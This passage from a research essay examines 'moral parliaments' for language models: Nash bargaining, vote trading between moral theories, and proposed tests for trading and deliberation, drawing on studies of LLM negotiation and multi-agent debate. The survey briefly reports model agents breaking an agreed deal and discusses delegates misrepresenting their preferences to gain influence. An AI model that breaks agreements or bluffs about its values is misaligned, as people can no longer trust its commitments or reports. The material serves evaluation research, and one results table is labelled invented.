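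Changing the seat shares wouldn't reveal this difference. With the original scores, the trade beats the lotteries for both theories when U's share is between about 9% and 83%. The weighted sum gives issue 1 to D and issue 2 to U over exactly the same range.

### The Nash bargaining solution

When several deals would benefit everyone, we need a rule for predicting which one the delegates will choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution, which selects the option x that maximises

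(u₁(x) − u₁(d))^a₁ × … × (uₙ(x) − uₙ(d))^aₙ.

uᵢ(x) is theory i's score for option x, d is the disagreement point, and aᵢ is the person's credence in theory i. Each bracket is a theory's gain from the deal, and only options that leave no theory worse off than d are eligible. In the two-issue example, the trade's product is 2.8^0.6 × 5.6^0.4, or about 3.7. No other combination of results has a higher product, even if the delegates can agree to lotteries.

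Dividing D's scores by ten multiplies every option's product by the same number, so the choice stays the same. Splitting a theory into identical copies makes no difference either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent. But besides the weights, the formula needs each theory's scores for lotteries as well as guaranteed outcomes, and someone has to specify the available options and the disagreement point.

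The most contested part is the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the delegates fail to agree. A union and an employer who fail to agree may face a strike, but there is no fact about what happens when the delegates are imaginary. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three main candidates: a lottery over the theories' favourite options, the worst available score for each theory, and something outside the negotiation, such as doing nothing. The first two both lead to the trade between U and D. A poor choice of disagreement point can bring back fanaticism. If failing to agree would be only slightly bad according to a theory with 1% credence but catastrophic according to a theory with much more, the delegates for the
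 second theory bargain from a weaker position and may lose.

The formula also has trouble with small agendas. Greaves's *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of a person with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% that it is seriously wrong. With only two options and a lottery as the disagreement point, no deal helps both sides, so the formula recommends eating meat with 90% probability. Greaves also notes that the method gives almost no guidance if the person has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. That theory can never gain, so its factor in the formula is always zero, which makes the whole product zero.

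Another objection concerns risk. Someone unsure whether to support a poverty charity or an animal charity may want to split the money. The Nash formula can recommend this, but a weighted coin toss that sends all the money to one charity scores just as well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that such people would be as happy with the coin toss. In 2019 they tentatively judged the Nash approach inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

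There is some evidence that people find the product more natural than the sum. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose the best compromise among three proposals affecting three equal groups. For example, one proposal might save two groups $101 per medical visit and the third group $1, while another saves every group $51. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201. When the largest sum and the largest product belonged to different proposals, people chose the proposal with the largest product 54% to 76% of the time, depending on which charts they saw, and the one with the largest sum 11% to 18% of the time.

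GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly in those cases. But when the same proposal had both the highest sum and the highest product, GPT-4 chose it more often than chance in only one of the four conditions, so its apparent preference for compromise may not come from either rule. The participants were also dividing benefits between groups of people, so their intuitions may not carry over to moral theories.

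### Bargaining with property instead of votes

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) models the delegates as owners in a market. Each theory receives a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it and may spend that share as it likes. The disagreement point is the outcome if the theories all spend their shares separately. Because the shares already reflect credence, the paper uses the Nash formula without the exponents.

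If one theory favours deworming pills and another favours soup kitchens, neither can gain from a contract, so the person divides the money in proportion to their credence in each theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider this the intuitive answer and note that a weighted sum would usually give all the money to one charity.

Contracts matter when the theories would undo each other's work. In one example, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which considers creating people wrong. She could fund fertility treatment, contraception or malaria nets. If f, c and m are the proportions of her money that go to each, the two theories' scores are

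10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

Under both theories, spending half the money on fertility and half on contraception scores 0, and spending it all on nets scores 3, so the delegates agree to fund the nets.

A weighted sum agrees with the market at equal credences, but they give different results when the credences are uneven. Suppose Jane has 70% credence in total utilitarianism and the scores are comparable. The weighted sum is 4f − 4c + 3m, which is highest when all the money goes to fertility. In the market, the disagreement point is a 70:30 split, which scores 4 for total utilitarianism and −4 for the other theory. The Nash formula sends about 34% of the money to fertility and 66% to nets, and both theories prefer this to the 70:30 split.

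Many questions people ask a language model involve nothing that can be divided. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest something close to proportional chances voting, with contracts made before the draw. If a contract still leaves the result to chance, the person could run the lottery or take the most probable option. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave this choice open and say they disagree among themselves about how plausible randomising is.

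### One lifelong bargain or many separate sittings

The trade between U and D is possible only if the parliament considers both issues together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to reduce extinction risk or to help homeless people. She splits her credence equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each cell gives the utilitarian score first.

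| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If Jenny treats the choices separately, the Nash formula recommends a fair coin toss for each, and the expected score is 0 under both theories. If she treats them as one choice, it recommends letting two people die and reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 under both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that nothing seems to determine how many decisions to group together, short of every decision in a lifetime, and nobody can plan that far ahead.

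Newberry and Ord describe the same difficulty as a dilemma. If the parliament sits separately for each decision, delegates can't concede something minor in one sitting in exchange for something important in a later one, so the resulting series of decisions can be worse by every theory's standards than another available series. A single sitting to decide everything avoids this but gives almost no practical guidance. They settle for convening the parliament when common sense suggests it, for decisions with real moral stakes and fairly clear options.

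Kaczmarek and colleagues think the size of the agenda can follow from the principle that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Nobody can decide now on a plan for the rest of their life, but Jenny can easily decide on any of her four combinations, so she should treat them as options in a single choice. They also quote a softer verdict from the 2024 version of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper, that the bargaining approach is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior to maximising expected choiceworthiness.

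A weighted sum avoids the problem if the scores are comparable and the issues are independent, because it can settle each issue separately and still get the best total. But it has the same problem if it first has to put the theories on a common scale. If we give U and D the same range of scores across both issues, D wins issue 1 and U wins issue 2, as in the trade. If we instead equalise the ranges one issue at a time, every win is worth 1 point to either theory, and U wins both issues by 0.6 to 0.4.

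A language model could usually trade votes only between issues that appear in its current context. If a user asks about the lie and the donation in separate conversations, the model answers each question without information about the other, so it can't trade votes between them.

### Voting agents with a budget

Delegates can also shift influence between issues without making a deal, by saving votes for later. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built such a system for a simulated agent that faced versions of the trolley problem in a small grid. Each moral theory was a voting agent with a fixed budget, which it could spend for or against any action, and the program scaled the votes by credence. They called this method Nash voting after the Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy, and it is different from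 the Nash bargaining solution.

With a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence won no matter how many lives were at stake, because both theories used their whole voting budget. When a second problem followed, with stakes unknown in advance, they used less of the budget on a low-stakes first problem, so the votes reflected the stakes to some extent.

The method never chose a compromise when each theory knew its opponent. That knowledge helps the larger party. Suppose U has 60 votes and D has 40, and each can split its votes between two issues. If D puts all 40 on issue 1 and U knows it, U can put 41 there and 19 on issue 2, and win both. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained each theory against an opponent it couldn't identify, compromises sometimes won.

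Their alternative, variance voting, replaced tactical votes with honest scores on a common scale. It took the stakes into account and found compromises, but adding a "doomsday" action that neither theory would choose changed some of its decisions. These agents used no language and had only a few actions to learn, so the results are evidence about voting rules, not about how well a language model bargains.

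### How well language models trade

Researchers call a trade like the one between U and D logrolling. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a game in which two players divide three books, a hat and two balls. The first player values each book and ball at 2 and the hat at 0. The second values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at 0. Both gain if the first takes the books and the second takes the hat, which leaves only the balls to negotiate.

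Language models reach agreements easily but often miss such gains. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations between pairs of model agents. Each negotiation covered five issues in a job offer or a supply contract, and each agent had a private table of points. Two issues suited a trade because the sides valued them differently, and on another both sides wanted the same result.

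The agents agreed in 96.2% of the negotiations, but only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could help one side without hurting the other. On average the deals wasted 20.5% of the available joint value, compared with 24.1% for deals drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides. In 76.6% of the deals, the agents missed the best result on the issue where their interests coincided. They did no better than the random deals on this measure or on Pareto optimality.

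One reason is that the agents often misjudged each other's priorities. They named the other side's most important issue correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Li and colleagues also gave the same transcripts to a model with its own table of points. It identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched that negotiator's, and 51.6% when its table was reversed. Delegates who assume others share their priorities will miss trades, because a trade works only when priorities differ.

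Telling the agents each other's priorities doesn't solve the problem. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B play both the buyer and the seller of a car, with ten terms to settle, and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. Some agents received a ranked summary of the other side's preferences. They used it early and accurately in their written reasoning, but often conceded what the other side wanted without asking for anything important in return. When only the seller had the information, the buyer did better and the seller did worse.

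Informing both sides raised their combined score only from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each side's ideal deal scores 1. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. The final agreement was also much more closely related to the first price mentioned than to the agents' priorities. In a moral parliament, that would give influence to whichever delegate spoke first, regardless of how many seats each held.

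How well models bargain depends on the setting and on their training. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models in supply-chain bargaining lost only 4.56% of the available value, including 2.89 percentage points from agreements on poor terms. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) found that small models often concede too much when they meet resistance, and that further training makes them more selective about what they concede. A delegate that gives in too easily loses influence that its seats should guarantee, so this kind of training could make influence in a simulated parliament more proportional to seats.

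None of these agents represented moral theories. The nearest work, *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), trains models on 25 pairs of opposed personas. One persona, for example, puts speed above everything else. Each pair has to agree on a single plan for a user's request. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) had panels of personas representing different moral views debate a medical dilemma, and they also considered one decision at a time. No published experiment appears to have given moral delegates several issues and measured whether they trade votes.

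### What a model needs to trade between conversations

The simplest arrangement is to put both issues in one prompt, along with the value profile and an instruction to let the delegates make deals. If the issues arrive in separate conversations, the model needs a record of who conceded what in the earlier one. A transcript or a list of past answers may not show this. For example, if the model advised against the lie, its answer may not show whether U's delegates conceded or lost a lottery.

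A program can keep a record that lists each issue, the side that conceded, how much that side lost by its own scores, and what it was promised in return. The record should also show when the other side has kept its promise. Otherwise, a later answer could fulfill the same promise twice or ignore it.

Models don't reliably keep track of their own deals. In the games in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), one agent proposed a split and, after the other agreed, worked out its position as if it had never made the offer. Another proposed taking six units of stone, and after its partner accepted, it openly broke the deal in the last turn.

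People use memory more effectively than models do. In *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), a human player learned in one conversation that two friends could take turns choosing a film, then suggested the same arrangement in a later conversation to get their way. Giving models more memory may not help them in the same way. *The Memory Curse* (2026) links expanded recall to weaker intentions to cooperate in model agents, and *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) describes a gap between trust and agreement when several models negotiate repeatedly.

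### How to test for trades

A tester can detect a trade by keeping one issue the same and changing the issue paired with it. With U still at 60% and D at 40%, the tester could add issue 3, which is whether to forge a signature so that a charity receives a gift a week sooner. Winning it is worth 1 to U and 20 to D. When issue 1 is paired with issue 3, U's delegates should give up the forgery in return for the lie. U then gets 2 instead of the 1.8 it expects from separate lotteries, and D gets 20 instead of 12. So D wins issue 1 when it is paired with issue 2, but U wins it when it is paired with issue 3.

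A weighted sum that equalises the theories' ranges across the whole agenda makes the same switch without any negotiation. To tell it apart from trading, the tester can add a pair of issues where the gains from trade are small:

| | Worth to U | Worth to D |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Issue 5 | 13 | 11 |

Separate lotteries give U 12 and D 8 on average. If D wins issue 4 and U wins issue 5, U gets 13 and D gets 9, so both gain. D takes the issue on which it has less at stake because U loses less by conceding it. But the weighted sum gives U both issues, by 4.2 to 3.6 on issue 4 and 7.8 to 4.4 on issue 5. Equalising the ranges doesn't change this, since both theories' scores already add up to 20.

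The following table assumes that the delegates bargain as if lotteries would settle any issue without a deal, but that plurality voting actually decides.

| | Issue 1 alone | Issue 1 with 2 | Issue 1 with 3 | Issue 4 with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, no deals | U | U | U | U |
| Weighted sum, original scores | D | D | D | U |
| Weighted sum, equal ranges across the agenda | U | D | U | U |
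| Trading whole issues | U | D | U | D |

The tester should start with dilemmas that state the points in the prompt, so that a wrong answer can't come from misjudging the stakes, and move to dilemmas without points later. A second question makes the prompt longer, and models can react to the added length alone. To control for this, the tester can pair issue 1 with a question on which both theories agree. That leaves nothing to trade, so the answer on issue 1 should be the same as when issue 1 appears alone.

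A larger test could use five issues with two possible results each, which gives 32 packages. A program can find every package that both theories prefer over separate lotteries, and compare the model's choice with a random pick from that list, as Li and colleagues did. Reading the transcript is a poor substitute for this comparison, because the agents in that study exchanged offers and concessions fluently but did little better than chance.

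Trades between conversations need a different test. The tester asks the same new question with three versions of the record, in which U owes D a concession, D owes U one, or neither owes anything. If the model acts on debts, the side that is owed should win more often than it does when neither owes anything. The tester then marks the debt as repaid and asks again. The advantage should disappear. If it doesn't, the model is probably just favouring the side the record mentions.

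A test with several delegates can adapt the reciprocity index from *NomicLaw* (2025), in which model agents propose and vote on laws. The index measures how often an agent votes for another agent that supported it in the previous round, as a share of its opportunities to do so. A delegate may return a vote because the proposal fits its own theory, so the test should count only returned votes that go against that theory.

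### Reasons not to want trades

A parliament that trades can look inconsistent. In the test above, the advice about the lie depends on whether the user also asks about a donation or a forgery, although neither affects the lie. That would count as an error under the fixed-profile test from the previous section. Separate majority votes can also produce the cycles mentioned earlier. Newberry and Ord call this intransitivity a major theoretical defect. They cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that any approach to uncertainty must be reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, too timid about them, or intransitive.

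Delegates who bargain also have a reason to lie. Suppose U's delegates claim that issue 1 is worth 8 to them instead of 2. The Nash formula then gives U issue 2 and a 38% chance of winning issue 1. U's true expected score rises from 10 to 10.75, while D's falls from 10 to 6.24. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't misrepresent their preferences, but nobody can do that for delegates played by a language model. Training may also encourage hard bargaining. In one environment in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, the share of messages containing phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose to 13.3%.

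In Li and colleagues' experiment, agents wasted 21.6% of the joint value when they were allowed to mislead and 19.5% when they had to be honest, a gap that could be chance. But agents that often misjudge what the other side wants may not be skilled enough to gain from deceiving it. A safer design would have the model score each option separately for each theory and let a program calculate the trade. The scores wouldn't need to be comparable between theories, and delegates would have no chance to bluff.

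Even an honest trade can be hard to explain to a user. Someone who gave U 60% of the weight might ask why the model advised against a harmless lie, and the true answer would be that D's delegates had conceded on a donation. The trade also depends on what the user does next. If the user never asks the second question, or moves twenty points to D before asking it, one side has conceded and received nothing in return. The model could propose both parts of the trade openly and let the user accept or reject them together before it acts on either, but only if it knows both questions at the start.

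## Testing for deliberation among perspectives

Unlike vote trading, an exchange of reasons can change what a delegate wants or lead to an option nobody had proposed. To tell deliberation from vote trading, a tester can privately ask each delegate after the talks what it would choose if it could decide alone. A delegate that only traded votes will give its original answer.

In a moral parliament, reasons should be able to change a delegate's view of a policy but not the moral theory the delegate represents. A utilitarian delegate may learn that a policy has bad side effects and turn against it, which changes utilitarianism's scores in the earlier notation. But if the delegate gives up utilitarianism, its seat in effect goes to another party. That changes w, which the user didn't ask for.

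Suppose a hospital must decide whether to take a ventilator from a patient who is doing badly and give it to one with better prospects. Utilitarianism has 60% of the seats and prefers moving the ventilator by 3 points, while deontology has 40% and prefers leaving it by 4 points. Under range voting, moving it wins by 1.8 to 1.6. A deontological delegate then points out that people will avoid a hospital that does this. The utilitarian delegates hadn't thought of that, and their preference for moving it shrinks to 1 point. Leaving it now wins by 1.6 to 0.6, although the seats are the same and nobody made a deal. So P(x, w) can depend on what the delegates tell one another as well as on the seats and the voting rule.

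### Several voices in one model

A language model's written argument can influence its verdict only if the model writes the argument first. The prompt in *Where Paths Split* asks for the verdict first, so the model cannot deliberate in writing before giving it.

The main evidence that one model can do something like deliberating comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The study compared reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, with ordinary assistants on 8,262 benchmark problems, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to search the chains of thought for signs of conversation. With length held constant, DeepSeek-R1 asked and answered its own questions 34.5 percentage points more often than DeepSeek-V3, shifted perspective 21.3 points more often, and reconciled conflicting views 19.1 points more often. In a task where DeepSeek-R1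 had to reword a sentence about hatred, Gemini found seven voices in its reasoning, including one that proposed wordings and one that objected when a wording added something new.

Kim and colleagues also found a feature in the internal states of a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". When they strengthened it while the model played a game of combining numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four signs of conversation became more common. The model also checked its results about six more times per problem. A single reasoner could do that too, but the researchers estimate that the extra checking and planning explain less than a quarter of the gain. Strengthening other conversational features, picked at random, raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening random features unrelated to conversation. Much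 of the gain may therefore come from this one feature rather than from conversation in general.

These results don't carry over easily to moral dilemmas. In the number game, the model can find a wrong suggestion by doing the arithmetic, but no such check can settle a dispute between a Kantian and a utilitarian. The voices also differed in personality and expertise, not in moral theory. When Kim and colleagues trained a small model with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting, questions and conflicts between perspectives became more common, but reconciliation hardly did. They suggest that the approaches were competing instead of working as a group. A moral parliament has to move beyond competition and reach a decision.

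Counting voices is also unreliable. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test of how well models handle collections of opinions, found that models tend to split one opinion into several. They also misjudge which side a passage is on when it concedes a point before rebutting it, as chains of thought often do. Kim and colleagues checked their judge on transcripts of human debates, where its counts correlated at 0.86 with the true number of speakers. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't show whether the judge would count one person having second thoughts as a single voice.

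Even if the voices are real, they may have no effect on the verdict. A model can write out a Kantian objection, add "on the other hand", and still give the answer it would have given without writing either. A reader can't rule this out from the text alone, because it may omit whatever produced the answer.

### Removing an argument

A tester can find out whether an argument matters by removing it:

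1. Give the model a dilemma and a weighted profile. Ask it to write an argument for each view, score each option from each view, and then decide.
2. Delete one view's argument but keep its weight in the profile. Have the model fill in the scores and the decision immediately, because it might restore the missing argument if it could write more reasoning.
3. Repeat this with other edits: delete a neutral passage of the same length, reword the argument, or replace it with a poor argument for the same conclusion.
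4. Run each version many times and compare the decisions.

With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between two versions can reach 7 percentage points, so detecting a 10-point effect on a single dilemma would take about 400 runs of each.

These invented results show how often three models leave the ventilator where it is, depending on what happens to deontology's argument:

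| Version | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Neutral passage deleted | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Argument reworded | 81% | 78% | 80% |
| Poor argument instead | 80% | 77% | 45% |
| Argument deleted | 79% | 42% | 40% |

Model A's decision doesn't depend on the argument at all. Model B's decision depends on whether a deontological argument is present, but a bad argument works as well as a good one. Only Model C's decision depends on the argument's content.

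Model C might still not be deliberating. Removing the argument may only lower the score it gives deontology's preference, which would mean that it represents deontology less well. The utilitarian scores are more informative. If the utilitarian preference for moving the ventilator is 1 point with deontology's argument in the text and 3 points without it, the argument changed another party's position.

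The test can also miss an argument that matters. If public trust appears in both the deontological and virtue ethics arguments, deleting only one argument may change nothing, so the tester should also delete both together.

Nobody appears to have published this test for a single model's moral reasoning. The closest experiments give each perspective to a separate agent and vary which agents take part.

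### Automated Parliaments

An early design for separate agents is the Automated Parliament that Ouwerx and colleagues proposed in 2023. Each delegate consists of three models: a generator that drafts answers, a modifier that edits other delegates' drafts, and an evaluator that scores answers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Every delegate receives the same question.
2. Each generator drafts an answer that fits its own theory.
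3. The drafts move around a circle. Each modifier edits the draft it receives to suit its own theory, while trying to keep it acceptable to the others, and passes it on until every other delegate has edited it.
4. Every evaluator scores every finished answer from 0 to 1.
5. The answer with the highest total w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ wins, where wⱼ is the credence in theory j and sⱼ is its evaluator's score.

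In an example from Ouwerx and colleagues, twenty people are stranded on an island with little food, and the editing produces an option that nobody proposed at the start. The deontologist's draft gives everyone an equal share. The utilitarian bases the shares instead on how many calories people say they need, and the virtue ethicist adds that people must not lie about their needs.

Producing new options is part of deliberation, but the modifiers don't explain their edits, and the evaluators' standards stay the same throughout. The final vote uses range voting. Credences weight the scores in that vote and in the modifiers' training, but the delegate for a theory with 1% credence writes as many drafts and makes as many edits as the delegate for a theory with 90%.

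Editing also lets delegates cheat. A modifier could change a draft to "it would be immoral to do this" and add its own preferred answer. It could also write an edit that appeals to everyone but neglects its own theory. To discourage this, the design gives a modifier the full bonus for a winning edit only if its own evaluator scores the edit highly enough.

The prototype did not test any of the editing. Ouwerx and colleagues gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers with human scores for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, then had them score 20 more. The squared error was 35%, 72% and 64% lower than when the same models gave each answer one overall score without seeing examples. The comparison was unfair because a single score cannot match three different human scores. One of the examples, which approves of lying to prevent harm, has human scores of 0, 1 and 0.3, so even the best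 single score, about 0.43, leaves a squared error of 0.53. The prototype shows that models can score an answer separately for each theory, but not that an exchange between delegates improves the answer.

### Identical agents that change their minds together

Having several copies of one model talk to each other is a good way to isolate the effect of discussion, because there are no seats to reassign and no competing interests to bargain over.

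In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had agents built on six models rate how acceptable an act was, from 1 to 7, either alone or after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of themselves. The researchers told the groups to work towards a consensus. After the last round, each agent wrote a private argument and gave a final rating.

Some of the dilemmas were personal, such as pushing someone to their death to save five people, and others were impersonal, such as flipping a switch with the same result. Discussion raised the ratings in personal dilemmas, with an estimated effect of 0.594 on a log-odds scale. This means the odds of a rating above any given point were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. Pairs and groups of three didn't differ significantly. Discussion didn't significantly change the ratings in impersonal dilemmas.

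Keshmirian and colleagues also used a questionnaire that separates two parts of utilitarian thinking: accepting harm as a means to a good end, and caring equally about everyone. The figures are log-odds, and positive numbers mean ratings were higher in groups.

| Model | Acceptability of the act | Harm as a means | Equal concern for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.65 | +3.35 | −0.27 (not significant) |
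| Qwen3 32B | +1.23 | −0.43 (not significant) | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.80 | +1.63 | −5.36 |
| QwQ | +0.69 | +2.61 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +0.68 | +1.43 | −0.23 (not significant) |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.57 (only in groups of three) | +1.67 | −1.15 |

According to the paper's text, equal concern rose when all the models were pooled, but in these figures it fell in five of the six. If these figures are right, calling the groups "more utilitarian" is misleading, because a consistent utilitarian accepts harm to one person only because everyone's welfare counts equally. The groups became more willing to accept harm, and Llama 3.3's groups also became more favourable to some decisions with worse overall outcomes. A tester who counted this as a gain for the utilitarian party would credit that party with votes that many utilitarians would reject.

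Still, the shift means that discussion can change a decision while the seats stay the same. The agents represented no particular theory, so it is unclear whether delegates with assigned theories would shift in the same way.

One published transcript suggests how it happens. Two agents discuss a dilemma in which an enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on one of a parent's two children, or on both if the parent refuses to choose. The agents rate whether choosing is acceptable, and their ratings climb from 2 to 5 in the first four turns and reach 6 by the eighth. Neither agent lowers its rating. A few new considerations come up, such as the parent's "moral resilience", but the later turns repeat earlier sentences almost word for word. The agents then give private ratings of 7 and 6, so they weren't just conceding in public to reach a deal.

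### Changing two members of a medical panel

Zohny's debate panels come closer to the removal test. In the scenario, 58 patients need ventilators but only 32 are available, and the panel must choose one of four allocation rules. OpenAI's o3 model played six personas, who made opening statements, replied to one another and voted by secret ballot. The first panel included a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist. For the second, Zohny replaced those two with a Kantian deontologist and a legal adviser and kept the other four.

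| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
| Intensive-care nurse | Withdrawal allowed | Lottery for ties |
| Consequentialist | Withdrawal allowed | Lottery for ties |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery for ties | One allocation, no withdrawal |
| The two who changed | Both for the lottery | Legal adviser for the lottery, deontologist for one allocation |

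"Withdrawal allowed" means doctors may move a ventilator to a patient with better prospects. The lottery rule forbids this and uses a weighted draw only when patients tie for the last ventilator.

The lottery won both votes 4–2. Replacing members can change the votes without anyone changing their mind, so only the four who stayed can provide evidence of deliberation. Three of them changed their votes after the discussion, although the paper's abstract says that four changed their final positions. If none of the four had changed, the lottery would still have won the second vote, with three votes against two for withdrawal and one for a single allocation.

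The consequentialist persona considered some of the same harms on both panels but reached opposite conclusions, using figures that the model had made up. On the first panel, it calculated that avoidable deaths outweighed harm to staff by about 6 to 1. On the second, it counted lawsuits, lost public trust and trauma among staff, and concluded that these outweighed the extra lives that withdrawal would save. The change looks like learning within a theory, but the persona had already weighed harm to staff on the first panel.

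Zohny ran each panel once, with some randomness in the model's word choice, so the votes might also have changed between two runs of the same panel. Running both panels 50 times would show how much of the change comes from membership. Keeping the legal adviser on the panel but deleting its speeches would then show whether its arguments caused that change.

### Agreement without persuasion

Agents can also change position because other agents disagree with them, whatever reasons those agents have. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) reports this effect in debates about who was to blame in 1,000 dilemmas from Reddit. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated for up to four rounds, either answering at the same time or taking turns.

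When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 gave its first verdict before reading the other model's argument. It later changed that verdict in 3.1% of debates with Claude and 0.6% of debates with Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 was the most conformist of the three. Each earlier verdict for an option in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by 9.2, compared with 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude. Nearly 90% of debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 ended in agreement in the first round when Claude spoke first, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first.

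Claude's arguments are unlikely to be much better when Claude speaks first. More likely, GPT-4.1 tends to follow a verdict it is shown before giving its own, and to stick to its own once it has given one. The first price had a similar influence in the car negotiations described earlier.

The values in the two models' explanations also converged. In simultaneous debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that never reached consensus. Persuasion could explain this, but a model that changes its verdict for any reason also has to change its explanation, and it could reuse the one the other model just gave.

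Agreement is also weak evidence of quality. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of models replayed human discussions of a logic problem. Models in reasoning mode agreed too readily, even more so than models in chat mode. On a new problem with the same logical structure, they still mostly agreed, but usually on a wrong answer.

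### Agents with value profiles

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. Eleven configurations of models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro completed 1,980 runs in groups of five. The topics came from 12 citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss a policy question. Each agent rated considerations, such as values and arguments, and ranked several policies before and after a group discussion. A third of the runs skipped the discussion, as a control.

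Flechtner measured success with the Deliberative Reason Index. For each pair of participants, it compares how similar their considerations are (the correlation c) with how similar their policy rankings are (the correlation p). Averaged over all pairs,

index = 1 − 2 × average of |c − p|.

Suppose two people's considerations correlate at 0.8 but their policy rankings correlate at 0.2. Their index is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. If discussion raises the correlation between their rankings to 0.7, the index rises to 0.8. Two people who disagree about everything can score well if they disagree about policies to the same extent as about considerations. The index therefore measures how clearly reasons are linked to conclusions, not how much people agree.

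When the agents received detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their index rose by about 0.029, compared with 0.099 for people. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on what to do about a bridge in Fremantle. On more contested questions, such as healthcare reform in Switzerland and begging in Uppsala, the index fell. The agent groups also started with about a third as much diversity as human groups.

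A small follow-up, with 60 discussions on three topics, is the closest match to a parliament with value profiles. Flechtner sorted real citizens' answers into five clusters per topic, wrote a value profile for each cluster, and gave each agent one profile. The agents now disagreed more than people do at the start. But the index didn't improve, and the wrong things changed:

| Change in agreement after discussion | Agents with profiles | People |
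|---|---|---|
| Considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Policy rankings | −0.008 | +0.104 |

A delegate in a moral parliament should keep its values but may change its mind about policies. These agents did nearly the reverse, because their views on the considerations that defined their profiles moved closer together while their policy rankings didn't. The considerations include factual claims as well as values, so some of the movement may be legitimate learning. If the values moved, the delegates drifted from the parties they represented, and a tester who checked only their policy choices wouldn't notice.

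### Learning, conformity or rethinking

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, model conformity mathematically. Each agent's belief is a set of counts. An agent with 6 counts for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one answers correctly with probability 0.6. It then sees the group's five answers, including its own, and adds each to its counts. If every agent starts with the same counts, an average of 3 of the 5 answers will be right, so the average new probability is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 0.6. Individual agents' probabilities move up or down by chance, but debate doesn't improve the average belief.

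The result assumes that agents count answers and ignore reasons, so it can't show that reasons never help. But it fits the paper's experiments fairly well. Across seven benchmarks, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% with a majority vote and at most 73.8% with debate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%.

The model also implies that something other than copying or conformity raised the ratings in the study by Keshmirian and colleagues. If the identical agents had only copied one another in this way, their average rating would have stayed the same. Conformity to the majority would probably have lowered it, since the models' average ratings for personal dilemmas were between 2.66 and 3.56 when they answered alone, below the midpoint of 4.

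Reasons might have done it, but so might the procedure. An agent in a group wrote six contributions before its final rating, while an agent working alone wrote one argument. Going over a terrible choice repeatedly may make it seem more acceptable even with no partner, and Keshmirian and colleagues describe no condition in which a lone agent wrote as much as one in a group. The instruction to seek consensus may also have discouraged dissent. Three extra conditions would help separate the explanations:

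| Condition | Learning from others' reasons | Conformity | Effect of repeated rethinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents see arguments but not ratings | Shift remains | Shift shrinks | Shift remains |
| Agents see ratings but not arguments | Shift disappears | Shift remains | Shift remains |
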